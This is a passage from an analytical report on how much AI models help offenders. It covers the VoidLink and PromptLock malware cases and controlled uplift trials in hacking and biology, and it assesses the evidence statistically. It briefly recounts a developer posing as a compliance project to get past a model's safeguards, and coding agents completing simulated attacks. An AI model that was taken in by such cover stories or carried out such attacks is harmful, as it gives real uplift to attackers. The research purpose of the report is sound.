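VoidLink's polished code fits all three explanations equally well, so it was never good evidence for a skilled team. The leaked files practically rule out a team without AI, but the published evidence barely distinguishes one developer from two or three. In January, Check Point Research wrote that a single individual was "likely" in charge. In its digest for January and February, Check Point Research (2026) omitted "likely" and stated that VoidLink had a single author.

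The company still regards the developer as capable. That may be right, but VoidLink's quality is weak evidence of skill if a model wrote the code. The initial codebase and design would be better evidence, if the developer made them. One module, meant to exploit a Linux flaw, was mistakenly built for Mac computers and wouldn't have worked, and leaving the server open was careless. Neither mistake proves inexperience, since the malware was unfinished and good programmers can be careless about security.

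The first reading explained VoidLink entirely by its makers' expertise, which hid any uplift from AI. The second reading supports the claim that AI saved the developer a lot of time and labour, but not that it supplied expertise the developer lacked. Without the open server, investigators might never have learned how the developer used AI.

### PromptLock: ransomware without a criminal

In August 2025, the security company ESET found a suspicious program on the file-checking website VirusTotal. ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program contained fixed prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model then wrote scripts to search a victim's files, copy some of them and encrypt them.

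ESET said it hadn't seen PromptLock in any attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished. But in the same announcement, ESET warned that AI tools help less technical attackers "punch above their weight". All ESET knew about the program's origin was that the person who uploaded it was in the United States, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*.

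Researchers at New York University had made PromptLock. Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author on a paper about the project, told CyberScoop that the team had uploaded the program during final testing. ESET updated its post on 3 September but stood by its description of PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware. That description of the program is defensible, but anyone who counted PromptLock as a case of criminal AI use was wrong. Raz thought the story had spread so widely because people presented the program as "in the wild", which ESET's post had not done.

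NYU Tandon's announcement, *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, states that the PromptLock prototype demonstrated complete attacks "without requiring coding knowledge". That may be true for someone who runs the finished program, but it is equally true of a ready-made ransomware kit. Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers built PromptLock. Their paper, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), reports that it could carry out an attack from scouting to the ransom demand under controlled conditions, though they left out movement between machines and advanced ways of avoiding detection. PromptLock is therefore evidence of what a model can do inside a program that experts designed, but not of what a beginner could build with a model.

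### Cover stories, feigned ignorance and borrowed code

Operators who lie to a model can also mislead investigators. VoidLink's developer began by telling the assistant not to write code or explain attack techniques, and presented the project as legal compliance work. Check Point Research thinks this was probably an attempt to get around the model's safeguards. The Chinese user who worked on torpedo defences claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence industry. An investigator who believes a false claim of expertise will underestimate uplift, and one who believes an expert's claim to be a student will overestimate it.

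Anthropic describes no attacker who pretended to be a beginner, but skilled attackers have reasons to do so. The model may answer a beginner's questions because they seem harmless, and appearing unskilled may mislead investigators. But the pretence is hard to keep up because the attacker needs answers that work. When the model makes a serious mistake, the attacker has to correct it in the conversation or fix it elsewhere, and either can leave a trace.

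Borrowed code can mislead investigators even when nobody intends to deceive them. Rid and Buchanan explain that widely used code does little to identify an attacker, but rare code can be strong evidence. Investigators linked the Stuxnet and Duqu malware to the same authors partly because the two shared modules that few people could have obtained. As evidence of skill, however, rare code shows only that somebody had access to it. Borrowed code can also make the model's contribution look larger than it was. The rocket group in Yemen had Claude adapt an open-source autopilot, so part of the credit for the resulting software belongs to the autopilot's programmers.

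### How confident can an investigator be?

Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree. Technical traces can often show how an intruder got in, but working out who was responsible, and why, takes more interpretation, so investigators are usually less confident about it. It is at least as hard to establish what the operator could have done without AI as it is to establish a motive. An investigator might reasonably have high confidence that an account produced working ransomware, moderate confidence that one person ran the account, and low confidence that this person couldn't have written the ransomware alone.

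More kinds of evidence can raise confidence in an attribution. When hackers broke into US government networks in the late 1990s, investigators combined computer records with intercepted communications, human sources and overhead images of suspected buildings, and eventually attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. But Rid and Buchanan note that attribution usually aims to identify an organisation or government. That isn't enough to judge an attacker's skill, because an intelligence service may employ both experts and trainees.

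Investigators need to set a separate level of confidence for each conclusion, as another Anthropic case shows. A user in China, who claimed to edit a defence publication and lead a team of three, used Claude to research microwave weapons and write briefings. Anthropic judged the work "state-grade", citing its breadth, formal methods of analysis and detailed reports with appendices of about 45 pages. Claude may have suggested some of those methods, and the user's colleagues may have contributed others. Unless investigators can tell from the logs who introduced each method, they can be confident that the briefings were sophisticated but much less confident that the user was skilled.

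## What have controlled trials found about AI uplift?

Controlled trials randomly assign volunteers to work with or without a model, so they can measure how often comparable people succeed without AI, information that case files lack. Their results also depend on how hard the tasks are and how well people use the model.

### Hacking with the chatbots of 2025

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned a hacking trial from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people attempted three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. The attacks were capture-the-flag challenges, in which people search for hidden text in systems that the organisers have deliberately left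 vulnerable. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds. Half could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without AI.

On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them.

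The gap between novices' and technical participants' gains from AI is also uncertain. Suppose the two groups were the same size, with about 39 novices using AI and 39 not, and AI raised the novices' success rate from 30% to 48%. (These rates are invented.) The margin of error would be about 21 points either way on the novices' 18-point gain, and about 30 points on the 13-point gap between the two groups' gains. Aguirre and colleagues accordingly call the evidence that novices gain more "limited".

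The 18-point rise alone also doesn't show how many of the successful novices needed AI. The lower bound on the probability of necessity would be 0.90 if success rose from 2% to 20%, but only 0.23 if it rose from 60% to 78%.

AI helped novices most on the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave novices basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. If the gain came mostly from motivation, AI changed how long novices kept trying more than what they could do.

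Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither result was statistically significant. These comparisons are also weaker than the others because they include only people who finished. If AI helped some slower people finish, their times would have lowered the AI group's average speed and hidden part of the gain.

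Refusals hindered some participants. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial may therefore understate how much the models could have helped without refusals.

A smaller study found a clearer gain by counting steps instead of completed attacks. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested 38 novices and compared those who had code written by mid-2025 models with those who had only the internet. Over 101 attempts at eight tasks, those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which treated each task as one result, was not significant. It estimated a 59% chance that a person with the code would outperform one without it (interval 46% to 72%), where 50% would mean no difference.

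Che and colleagues also report that weaker performers closed 47% of the gap to the top performers when they had AI-written code. Part of this gain may be regression to the mean. Some people do badly on a task because they are having a bad day, and they tend to do better next time with or without help.

### Agents on the same challenges

In RAND's trial, chatbots gave advice and people had to act on it. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues later gave the same challenges to the coding agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and all the challenges together cost less than $20. People in the trial had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges and almost always failed.

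The retest had no human participants, no comparison group and no random assignment. The researchers ran the agents themselves, so the result shows what the models can do nearly alone, not how many novices would install Claude Code, give it a workable instruction and recognise when it had stalled. One agent also benefited from progress a different model had already made on the same system, so not every success was independent.

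Still, the claim in the title is plausible for these challenges. The researchers wrote prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and their oversight was mostly dealing with hung processes. A novice could probably learn to do both. The trial also provides part of the missing baseline, since almost nobody completed the harder attacks without AI. If most novices could now complete them with an agent, nearly all who succeeded would have needed AI or some other substantial help.

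Sperisen and colleagues point out that nobody was defending the systems in these challenges, so real networks may be harder to attack. Agents have improved since then. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed an AISI test that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. This test also involved models working without human novices.

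### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

The most careful trial in biology found almost no difference in its main result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that used non-pathogenic substitutes and together modeled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence.

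An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The organisers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet-only group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block some biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

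Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three-quarters of the time (P = 0.759). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the success rate by about three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had an effect anywhere in between.

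The interval is so wide because the tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected. Before the trial, they assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Given the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a similar calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people per group.

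The trial is more informative about how many novices succeed with AI than about how much AI helps. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% would complete the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. The result practically rules out the 27%, since the confidence interval for the AI group extends only to about 13%. But it is still compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by 2.25, the ratio of the two predictions.

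Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Using a model chosen after seeing the results, they combined all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Together these results suggest a modest benefit, but none establishes that AI helps novices complete the whole sequence.

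Participants' opinions were a poor measure of whether AI helped. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

Many people took the main result as evidence that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that a chatbot can't teach. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and at RAND, challenged this explanation. They compared the AI group's chat transcripts with its laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, which began with choosing materials and a method, a step that needed only a computer.

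According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials asked for the right ones. But many of them had requested both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks show that only 29 people used the right materials and the right method in their final attempt. Twelve of them completed the task, which is 41% of the 29, compared with 21% of the 56 in the original count. The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

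The 41% figure may overstate success in hands-on work, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, the reanalysis weakens the argument that better models could not have helped.

### Biology questions at a computer

A study by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found much larger gains with some of the same models. The researchers gave biology novices difficult questions and coding tasks from eight sets of tests. Participants could use either several AI models or the internet alone, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

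Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so novices with AI were right about three and a half times as often. This gain is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. They report that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups.

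The study had few participants, however. Ten people without science backgrounds did the written and multiple-choice tests, which made up six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without AI, so the tasks they did with AI were not chosen at random. Another 47 people with scientific training and programming experience did the coding and long-form tasks, mostly one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a condition. Comparing each novice's results with and without AI removes differences in ability between people, but ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about novices in general.

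Most participants in the written tests were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. Zhang and colleagues say this gave them little reason to cheat. It also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no AI.

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. On a set of virology problems, for example, the novices scored 0.28 with AI and 0.05 without it, and the experts scored 0.22. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. So AI can make up for a lack of training on such questions, but these novices might not outperform an expert who had the same time or the same models.

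The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 0.49 alone, while novices using AI scored 0.25. Someone better at judging when to trust the models might have gained considerably more than these participants.

AI made no clear difference on a long virology exercise, where people scored 0.53 with it and 0.58 without it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the exercise. They suspect that this removed the hardest part for the group without AI, finding the right source. Their instructions also left out a required section by mistake, so this exercise is weaker evidence than the others.

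### Why the biology results differ

Both biology studies used leading models from mid-2025 but differed in almost everything else, so model quality can't explain much of their disagreement.

| | Active Site | Scale AI and SecureBio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work | Physical laboratory tasks | Questions and coding at a computer |
| Main measure | Completing three core tasks | Accuracy on separate questions |
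| Time | Eight weeks | Up to 13 hours per task |
| Experience with AI | Four hours of training for everyone | Some had evaluated models or practised writing prompts |
| Effect of AI | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) | Odds of a right answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |

Physical work is probably part of the explanation, since a novice with good instructions can still contaminate a sample. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus. That task is closer to answering Scale AI's questions than to doing Active Site's laboratory work. But 31 of the 60 people in Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis went wrong on choices they could have made at a desk, so physical skill was not the only problem.

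A trial's main measure matters at least as much. Even with AI, the novices in Scale AI's study got roughly five out of six answers wrong. Suppose a project needs three right answers in a row, and AI raises the chance of each from 5% to 17%. The chance of getting all three rises about fortyfold, from 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 200, but a trial with 77 people in each group would probably still produce no successes. Active Site's participants could retry as often as they liked, so their chances were much better than this, but a large gain on single questions can still go undetected in a trial that counts only finished projects.

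Eight weeks also gave the internet group time to catch up. AI users succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, so an earlier deadline might have produced a larger difference in success rates. Scale AI's participants had hours rather than weeks, and on most tests those without AI hardly became more accurate as they kept working.

Finally, people differed in how well they got useful information from the models. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. More practice might have increased the benefit, but heavier use alone probably would not have, because people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture.

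### Ordinary work beyond people's training

Two large trials outside security and biology tested more directly whether AI lets people do work they have no training for. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave AI to some of 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. Some tasks came from the curriculum and others deliberately went beyond it. AI raised productivity on the tasks beyond the curriculum by 26–31 percentage points. The apprentices with AI understood the tasks no worse immediately afterwards than those without it, unlike the programmers given AI in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

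In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied 573 consultants and gave some of them access to ChatGPT, and training in using it, for data science tasks outside their skills. ChatGPT couldn't solve these tasks alone. The consultants who had it scored higher than the comparison group on three tasks, but lower than expert data scientists. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better than the comparison group at answering technical questions.

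The consultants therefore depended on the model for their better results and had learned little they could use without it. Both trials are good evidence that AI can help people do work beyond their training when the task is well defined and they already have related skills. The IT apprentices and consultants were not beginners in the sense that Active Site's participants were.

### Who gained most at NeuroGrid?

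NeuroGrid, a hacking competition in November 2025, is the largest of these comparisons and the hardest to interpret. The organiser, the security training company Hack The Box, compared 958 human-only teams with 120 teams that directed AI agents. All teams had 72 hours to attempt the same 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* calls this a "controlled comparison", but teams were not randomly assigned to use AI. Those that knew how to set up agents may have been better at hacking to begin with.

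Summaries of the results contradict each other. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that lower-ranked teams had the largest advantage in solving challenges. The original figures explain most of the disagreement.

| Teams compared | Solve rate with AI, relative to human-only teams | Speed with AI, relative to human-only teams |
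| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

AI teams' advantage in the share of challenges solved was larger among lower-ranked teams, while their advantage in speed was larger among top teams. AI teams didn't solve fewer challenges on average at any level, so these figures don't support the claim that AI "hinders rookies". The claim probably reflects Hack The Box's warning that beginners may produce more with AI without learning to check the results. That may be true, but the competition didn't measure what participants learned.

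We can't tell who gained most even from the original figures. Hack The Box ranked teams by their competition results, which included any help from AI, so a weak team with an excellent agent would count as elite. If the company ranked the two groups separately, the top 5% of AI teams was only six teams. The speed figures also leave out every team that failed to solve a challenge.

The 3.2 figure is an average of ratios, which can exaggerate the overall advantage. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, while 2% and 0.2% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 10, which average 6, but AI teams solve only about 2.1 times as many challenges per team. Hack The Box averages the ratios so that popular challenges don't dominate the result, but this gives a lot of weight to challenges that very few teams solved.

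Hack The Box also describes one of its main results inconsistently. It says that AI teams solved 27% of challenges and human-only teams solved 16%, but in a press release it attributes the 16% to "top human-only teams". The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. NeuroGrid is reasonable evidence that teams with agents were generally faster and solved more, but not that the agents caused the whole difference.

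### Trials and the pace of new models

There is still little published evidence from trials of novices using the agents of 2026. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agent framework on competition challenges. The study can describe how a beginner works with agents, but it can't estimate uplift because it had only one participant and no comparison group.

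AI models go out of date before trials of them finish. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation group that employs one of the trial's senior authors. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before it ended, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

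For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies and found that changing models and unclear baselines were common problems. Comparison groups can also use AI without permission, which makes uplift look smaller. Four people in Active Site's internet group admitted occasionally using AI, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, so the published trials are a selected sample too.

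The median study in those interviews had 110 participants. If 10% of people succeed without AI, a trial of that size has a 90% chance of detecting a difference only if AI raises the success rate to about 32%. Many trials that found no significant effect could therefore have missed a doubling of the success rate.

Trials need far fewer people to detect large effects. If eight out of ten novices with agents completed one of RAND's harder attacks and none of ten without AI did, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials.

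## Can trial results be applied to a real case?

An investigator can't easily use success rates from a trial of novices to judge whether Carl needed the model to break into the retailer's server, because trials and criminal cases differ in almost every respect that affects those rates.

| | Randomised uplift trial | Case investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question answered | How much does access to AI change this group's success rate? | What did this person do with the model? |
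| Baseline | Chosen in advance, often the internet without AI | Unobserved, so investigators have to infer it |
| Population | Volunteers who pass eligibility checks | People a company detected and chose to write about |
| Motivation | Pay, curiosity, a wish to help research | Money, politics, a government's orders |
| Time | Fixed, from hours to weeks | Up to the offender, sometimes months |
| Model version | Usually known, but may change during the trial | Known for the company's own models, rarely for others |
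| Safeguards | Sometimes switched off | Switched on, unless the offender gets around them |
| Outcome | Finishing a task the researchers set | Real harm, or a product nobody has tested |
| Main bias | Volunteers and tasks may not resemble real crime | Failures and undetected successes are missing |

### When a trial's rates fit an offender

The bounds on the probability of necessity depend on two success rates, p1 with the model and p0 under the baseline. A trial's rates apply to Carl only if people like him would have succeeded at the same rates on his task, with his model, deadline and available alternatives. His decision to use the model must also give us no further information about his chances of success, which is doubtful.

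If a trial reports results by skill level, an investigator can correct for one of these differences. Suppose half the participants are beginners, whose success rate rises from 10% to 40% with AI, and half are technicians, whose rate rises from 60% to 70%. The overall rate rises from 35% to 55%, which gives a lower bound of 0.36, but the bound is 0.75 for beginners and 0.14 for technicians. If the investigator estimates from Carl's log, including his success, that there is a 70% chance he was a beginner, the lower bound for Carl is 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.14, or about 0.57.

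Comparing a real attacker with trial participants works only for traits that the researchers measured and that can be seen in the log. Persistence is probably just as important as skill, but researchers can't recruit the malicious actors whose persistence matters most. Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that studies have to use students, professionals or experts instead, and that these people have different motives and constraints.

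Recruitment filters the volunteers further. For *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, researchers invited over 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. After checking their degrees, coursework and other details by hand, they had 527 usable "red teams", or stand-ins for attackers. These checks help match skill, but they also exclude anyone unwilling to be checked, which presumably includes most criminals.

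Motivation can make a trial's estimate of uplift too high or too low. RAND's researchers thought AI might have helped novices partly by encouraging them to continue. A determined criminal doesn't need encouragement, so the trial would overstate uplift for them. But a determined criminal may also work harder to get good answers from the model. Active Site gave its participants four hours of training. One of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that someone new to generative AI will probably gain little from it, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it.

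People may also use AI differently under pressure. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a live hacking contest in which many teams planned to work alongside an AI assistant but ended up handing it entire tasks. Novices' poor prompts led to errors and failures. A low-pressure trial might therefore poorly predict how the same people would perform in a race to exploit a newly published flaw.

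A short deadline tends to exaggerate dependence on AI if people without it could do the task, but slowly. Active Site didn't let participants study the tasks at home, so a criminal who studied in the evenings could learn much more in the same eight weeks. A short deadline can also hide uplift if the task is too hard to finish in time even with AI.

The trial's baseline may also be weaker than the offender's real alternatives. Hong and colleagues blocked email and messaging for Active Site's participants and let them read forums but not post. Carl could have asked a friend, hired someone or chosen an easier server. Trials usually test one route to a goal, and an offender who fails on that route can try another. On the other hand, Active Site supplied a working laboratory and did not test acquiring materials, a task an offender would have to do and a model might help with.

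Even a trial that otherwise matches the case well can be out of date, because models and safeguards change quickly. Almost nobody completed RAND's harder attacks with the chatbots of 2025, but Sperisen and colleagues found that agents could complete them in 2026. The old rates would therefore badly understate p1 for someone who used an agent, while the new rates would overstate it for someone who used a chatbot in 2025.

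The effect of safeguards varies between studies. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, while half of RAND's participants with AI met refusals. In Scale AI and SecureBio's study, Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty overcoming safeguards. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that the same model began refusing more requests while the team was preparing a study. An investigator therefore needs to know the model's name and which safeguards were active on the day the model was used.

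### What the published rates imply

Even if an offender matched a trial perfectly, the published success rates would often be consistent with a wide range of values for the probability of necessity. The table uses these rates without accounting for sampling error.

| Trial result | With AI | Without AI | Probability of necessity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active Site, three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0 to 1 |
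| Active Site, cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| Active Site, cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.22 to 0.47 |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, accuracy on questions | about 17% | about 5% | about 0.71 to 1 |

For the core tasks, the success rate was lower with AI, so the lower bound is zero. The upper bound is 1 because success was so rare that AI could have been necessary for all four people who succeeded with it. If the true effect were at the top of the confidence interval, with AI making success 2.62 times as likely, the lower bound would be 0.62. (When AI multiplies the success rate by R, the lower bound is 1 − 1/R.)

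The cell culture result is more informative because success was common without AI. If the measured rates are right, at least 35% of those who succeeded with AI would have succeeded without it. But allowing for sampling error widens the range for all participants to roughly 0 to 0.87.

The narrowest range comes from people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Of the 64 in each group, 51 succeeded with AI and 40 without. Only 24 failed without AI, so if the groups were comparable, AI was necessary for at most 24 of the 51 successes. But participants partly chose how often to attend, so random assignment doesn't guarantee this result as it does the result for all participants. If AI kept some struggling people coming to the laboratory, the groups were no longer comparable.

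RAND's trial isn't in the table because the summary by Aguirre and colleagues doesn't give either group's success rate. With only the 18-point gain for novices, the lower bound could be anything from 0.18 to 1.

Scale AI and SecureBio's accuracy figures, 5% without AI and 17% with it, give a lower bound of 0.71 on the chance that a novice needed AI to get a single answer right, averaged over many questions. The headline figure of 4.16 would give 0.76, but it is an odds ratio, and the bound should be calculated from a ratio of success rates. We can infer little from the 0.71 about whether a particular offender needed AI to finish a project.

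The difference matters because projects combine answers in different ways. For the earlier project that needs three right answers in a row, these rates give a probability of necessity of at least 0.97. Suppose instead that a project has 20 possible approaches, each with the same independent chance of working, and only one has to work. A novice would have a 64% chance of success without AI and a 98% chance with it. The probability of necessity is then only 0.34 to 0.37, although the accuracy on each question hasn't changed.

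AI also helps more with some tasks than with others. In the same study, novices' scores on a set of virology problems rose from 0.051 to 0.277 with AI, which would give a lower bound of 0.82. On the long virology exercise, they scored no higher with AI. An investigator would need to know which of these tasks the offender's work resembled, which an average over all of them doesn't show.

### Logs and experiments in software development

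Software development is one of the few fields where estimates from logs can be compared with estimates from experiments. METR has used both methods to study developers, though not on the same people and tasks.

METR (2026) had experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). A second study began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study (interval 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less time among the 47 new recruits (interval 15% less to 9% more).

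METR considers the second set of figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they withheld tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks the estimates probably understate the gain from AI, since the experiment missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

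METR (2026) studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. GPT-5 read compressed transcripts and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work. METR compared this estimate with the time staff spent, counted as ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. By this measure, staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person.

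Those figures are far higher than the experimental ones, since 18% less time means working only about 1.2 times as fast. Some of the gap may be real, because the staff, tools and tasks were different. The experiment also had people work on one task at a time, while the staff member with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at once on average. But METR calls its figures from logs a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, for reasons that also apply to misuse:

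- GPT-5 usually gave longer estimates than people did. METR had only 34 human estimates to check it against, and it was typically wrong by a factor of two or three.
- GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful when the user left without complaining, so some failed work may have counted as time saved.
- People use AI for the tasks where they expect it to help, so the logs leave out work where it would have saved less.
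- Some of the work would never have happened without AI. In a sample of eight code changes, this was true of three and a half, which made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI.

METR lists comparing its log-based figures with a randomised trial as future work, so nobody yet knows how to convert those figures into causal effects.

Anthropic has used a similar method on 100,000 conversations with Claude. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken people 1.4 hours on average without AI, at a labour cost of $55, and that AI cut the time by 80%, a fivefold speedup. METR (2026) argues that this speedup probably overstates the general gain, because within any kind of work people shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most.

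METR makes the problem precise by defining two kinds of uplift. Let t0 and t1 be the time a task takes without and with AI, and let x0 and x1 be how many such tasks a person chooses to do before and after getting AI. Adding up over all kinds of task:

uplift on old tasks = Σ(t0 × x0) / Σ(t1 × x0)

uplift on new tasks = Σ(t0 × x1) / Σ(t1 × x1)

Suppose Dora, the experienced hacker, used to spend ten hours on each attack, nine breaking into a company and one researching it beforehand. With AI, the break-in takes six hours and the research three minutes. She uses the remaining four hours to research 80 companies instead of one. Her old work would now take 6.05 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is about 1.7. Her new work, which is all an investigator can see in her log, would have taken 89 hours by hand instead of ten, so the uplift on new tasks is 8.9.

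Anthropic made a similar comparison when it judged that, a year earlier, the attacks in its September 2026 report would have required many skilled people. That may be true of the work the attackers did, but without AI they might have chosen to do much less of it. Epoch AI, a research group, warns that its own estimate of the engineering effort in AI-assisted code has the same problem, because without AI, engineers would have built less or built something different.

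METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which staff said they wouldn't otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. They could presumably have done much of it if they had thought it worth the time, and the same may be true of some attackers.

An arrested hacker's claim that a chatbot made the crime possible is weak evidence, even if the hacker is being honest, because people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's early 2025 experiment, professionals overestimated AI's effect on their own task time by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026).

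### Combining the evidence in risk models

Researchers can estimate how much AI adds to the total harm from many offenders, instead of asking whether it made the difference for one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) does this with models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model calculates the expected harm per year by multiplying the four quantities in Murray's methodology: attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage.

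The chance of success depends on the steps in the attack, which the researchers took from MITRE ATT&CK. Suppose an attack has three steps with success rates of 50%, 40% and 25%, so 5% of attempts succeed. If 100 attackers make ten attempts each a year and a success costs the victim $20,000, the expected harm is $1 million. Now suppose AI raises the last step's rate to 40%, the number of attackers to 120 and their attempts to 15. The success rate becomes 8%, and the expected harm rises to $2.88 million. (These figures are invented.)

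About 65% of the new total is additional harm. But once someone has made an attempt, the chance that AI was necessary for it to succeed could be as low as 0.03/0.08, or about 0.38. Much of the additional harm comes from more people making more attempts, so crime can increase a lot even if AI has only a modest effect on what each attacker can do.

To fill in the risk models, Murray and his co-authors first estimated each quantity for attackers who made little or no use of AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then needed to turn AI models' scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, into changes in these quantities. For one kind of attack, they ran a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They also had language models play the experts to produce estimates for all nine risk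 models. Finally, they used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing values at random from the ranges of estimates many times, to get a range for the total harm.

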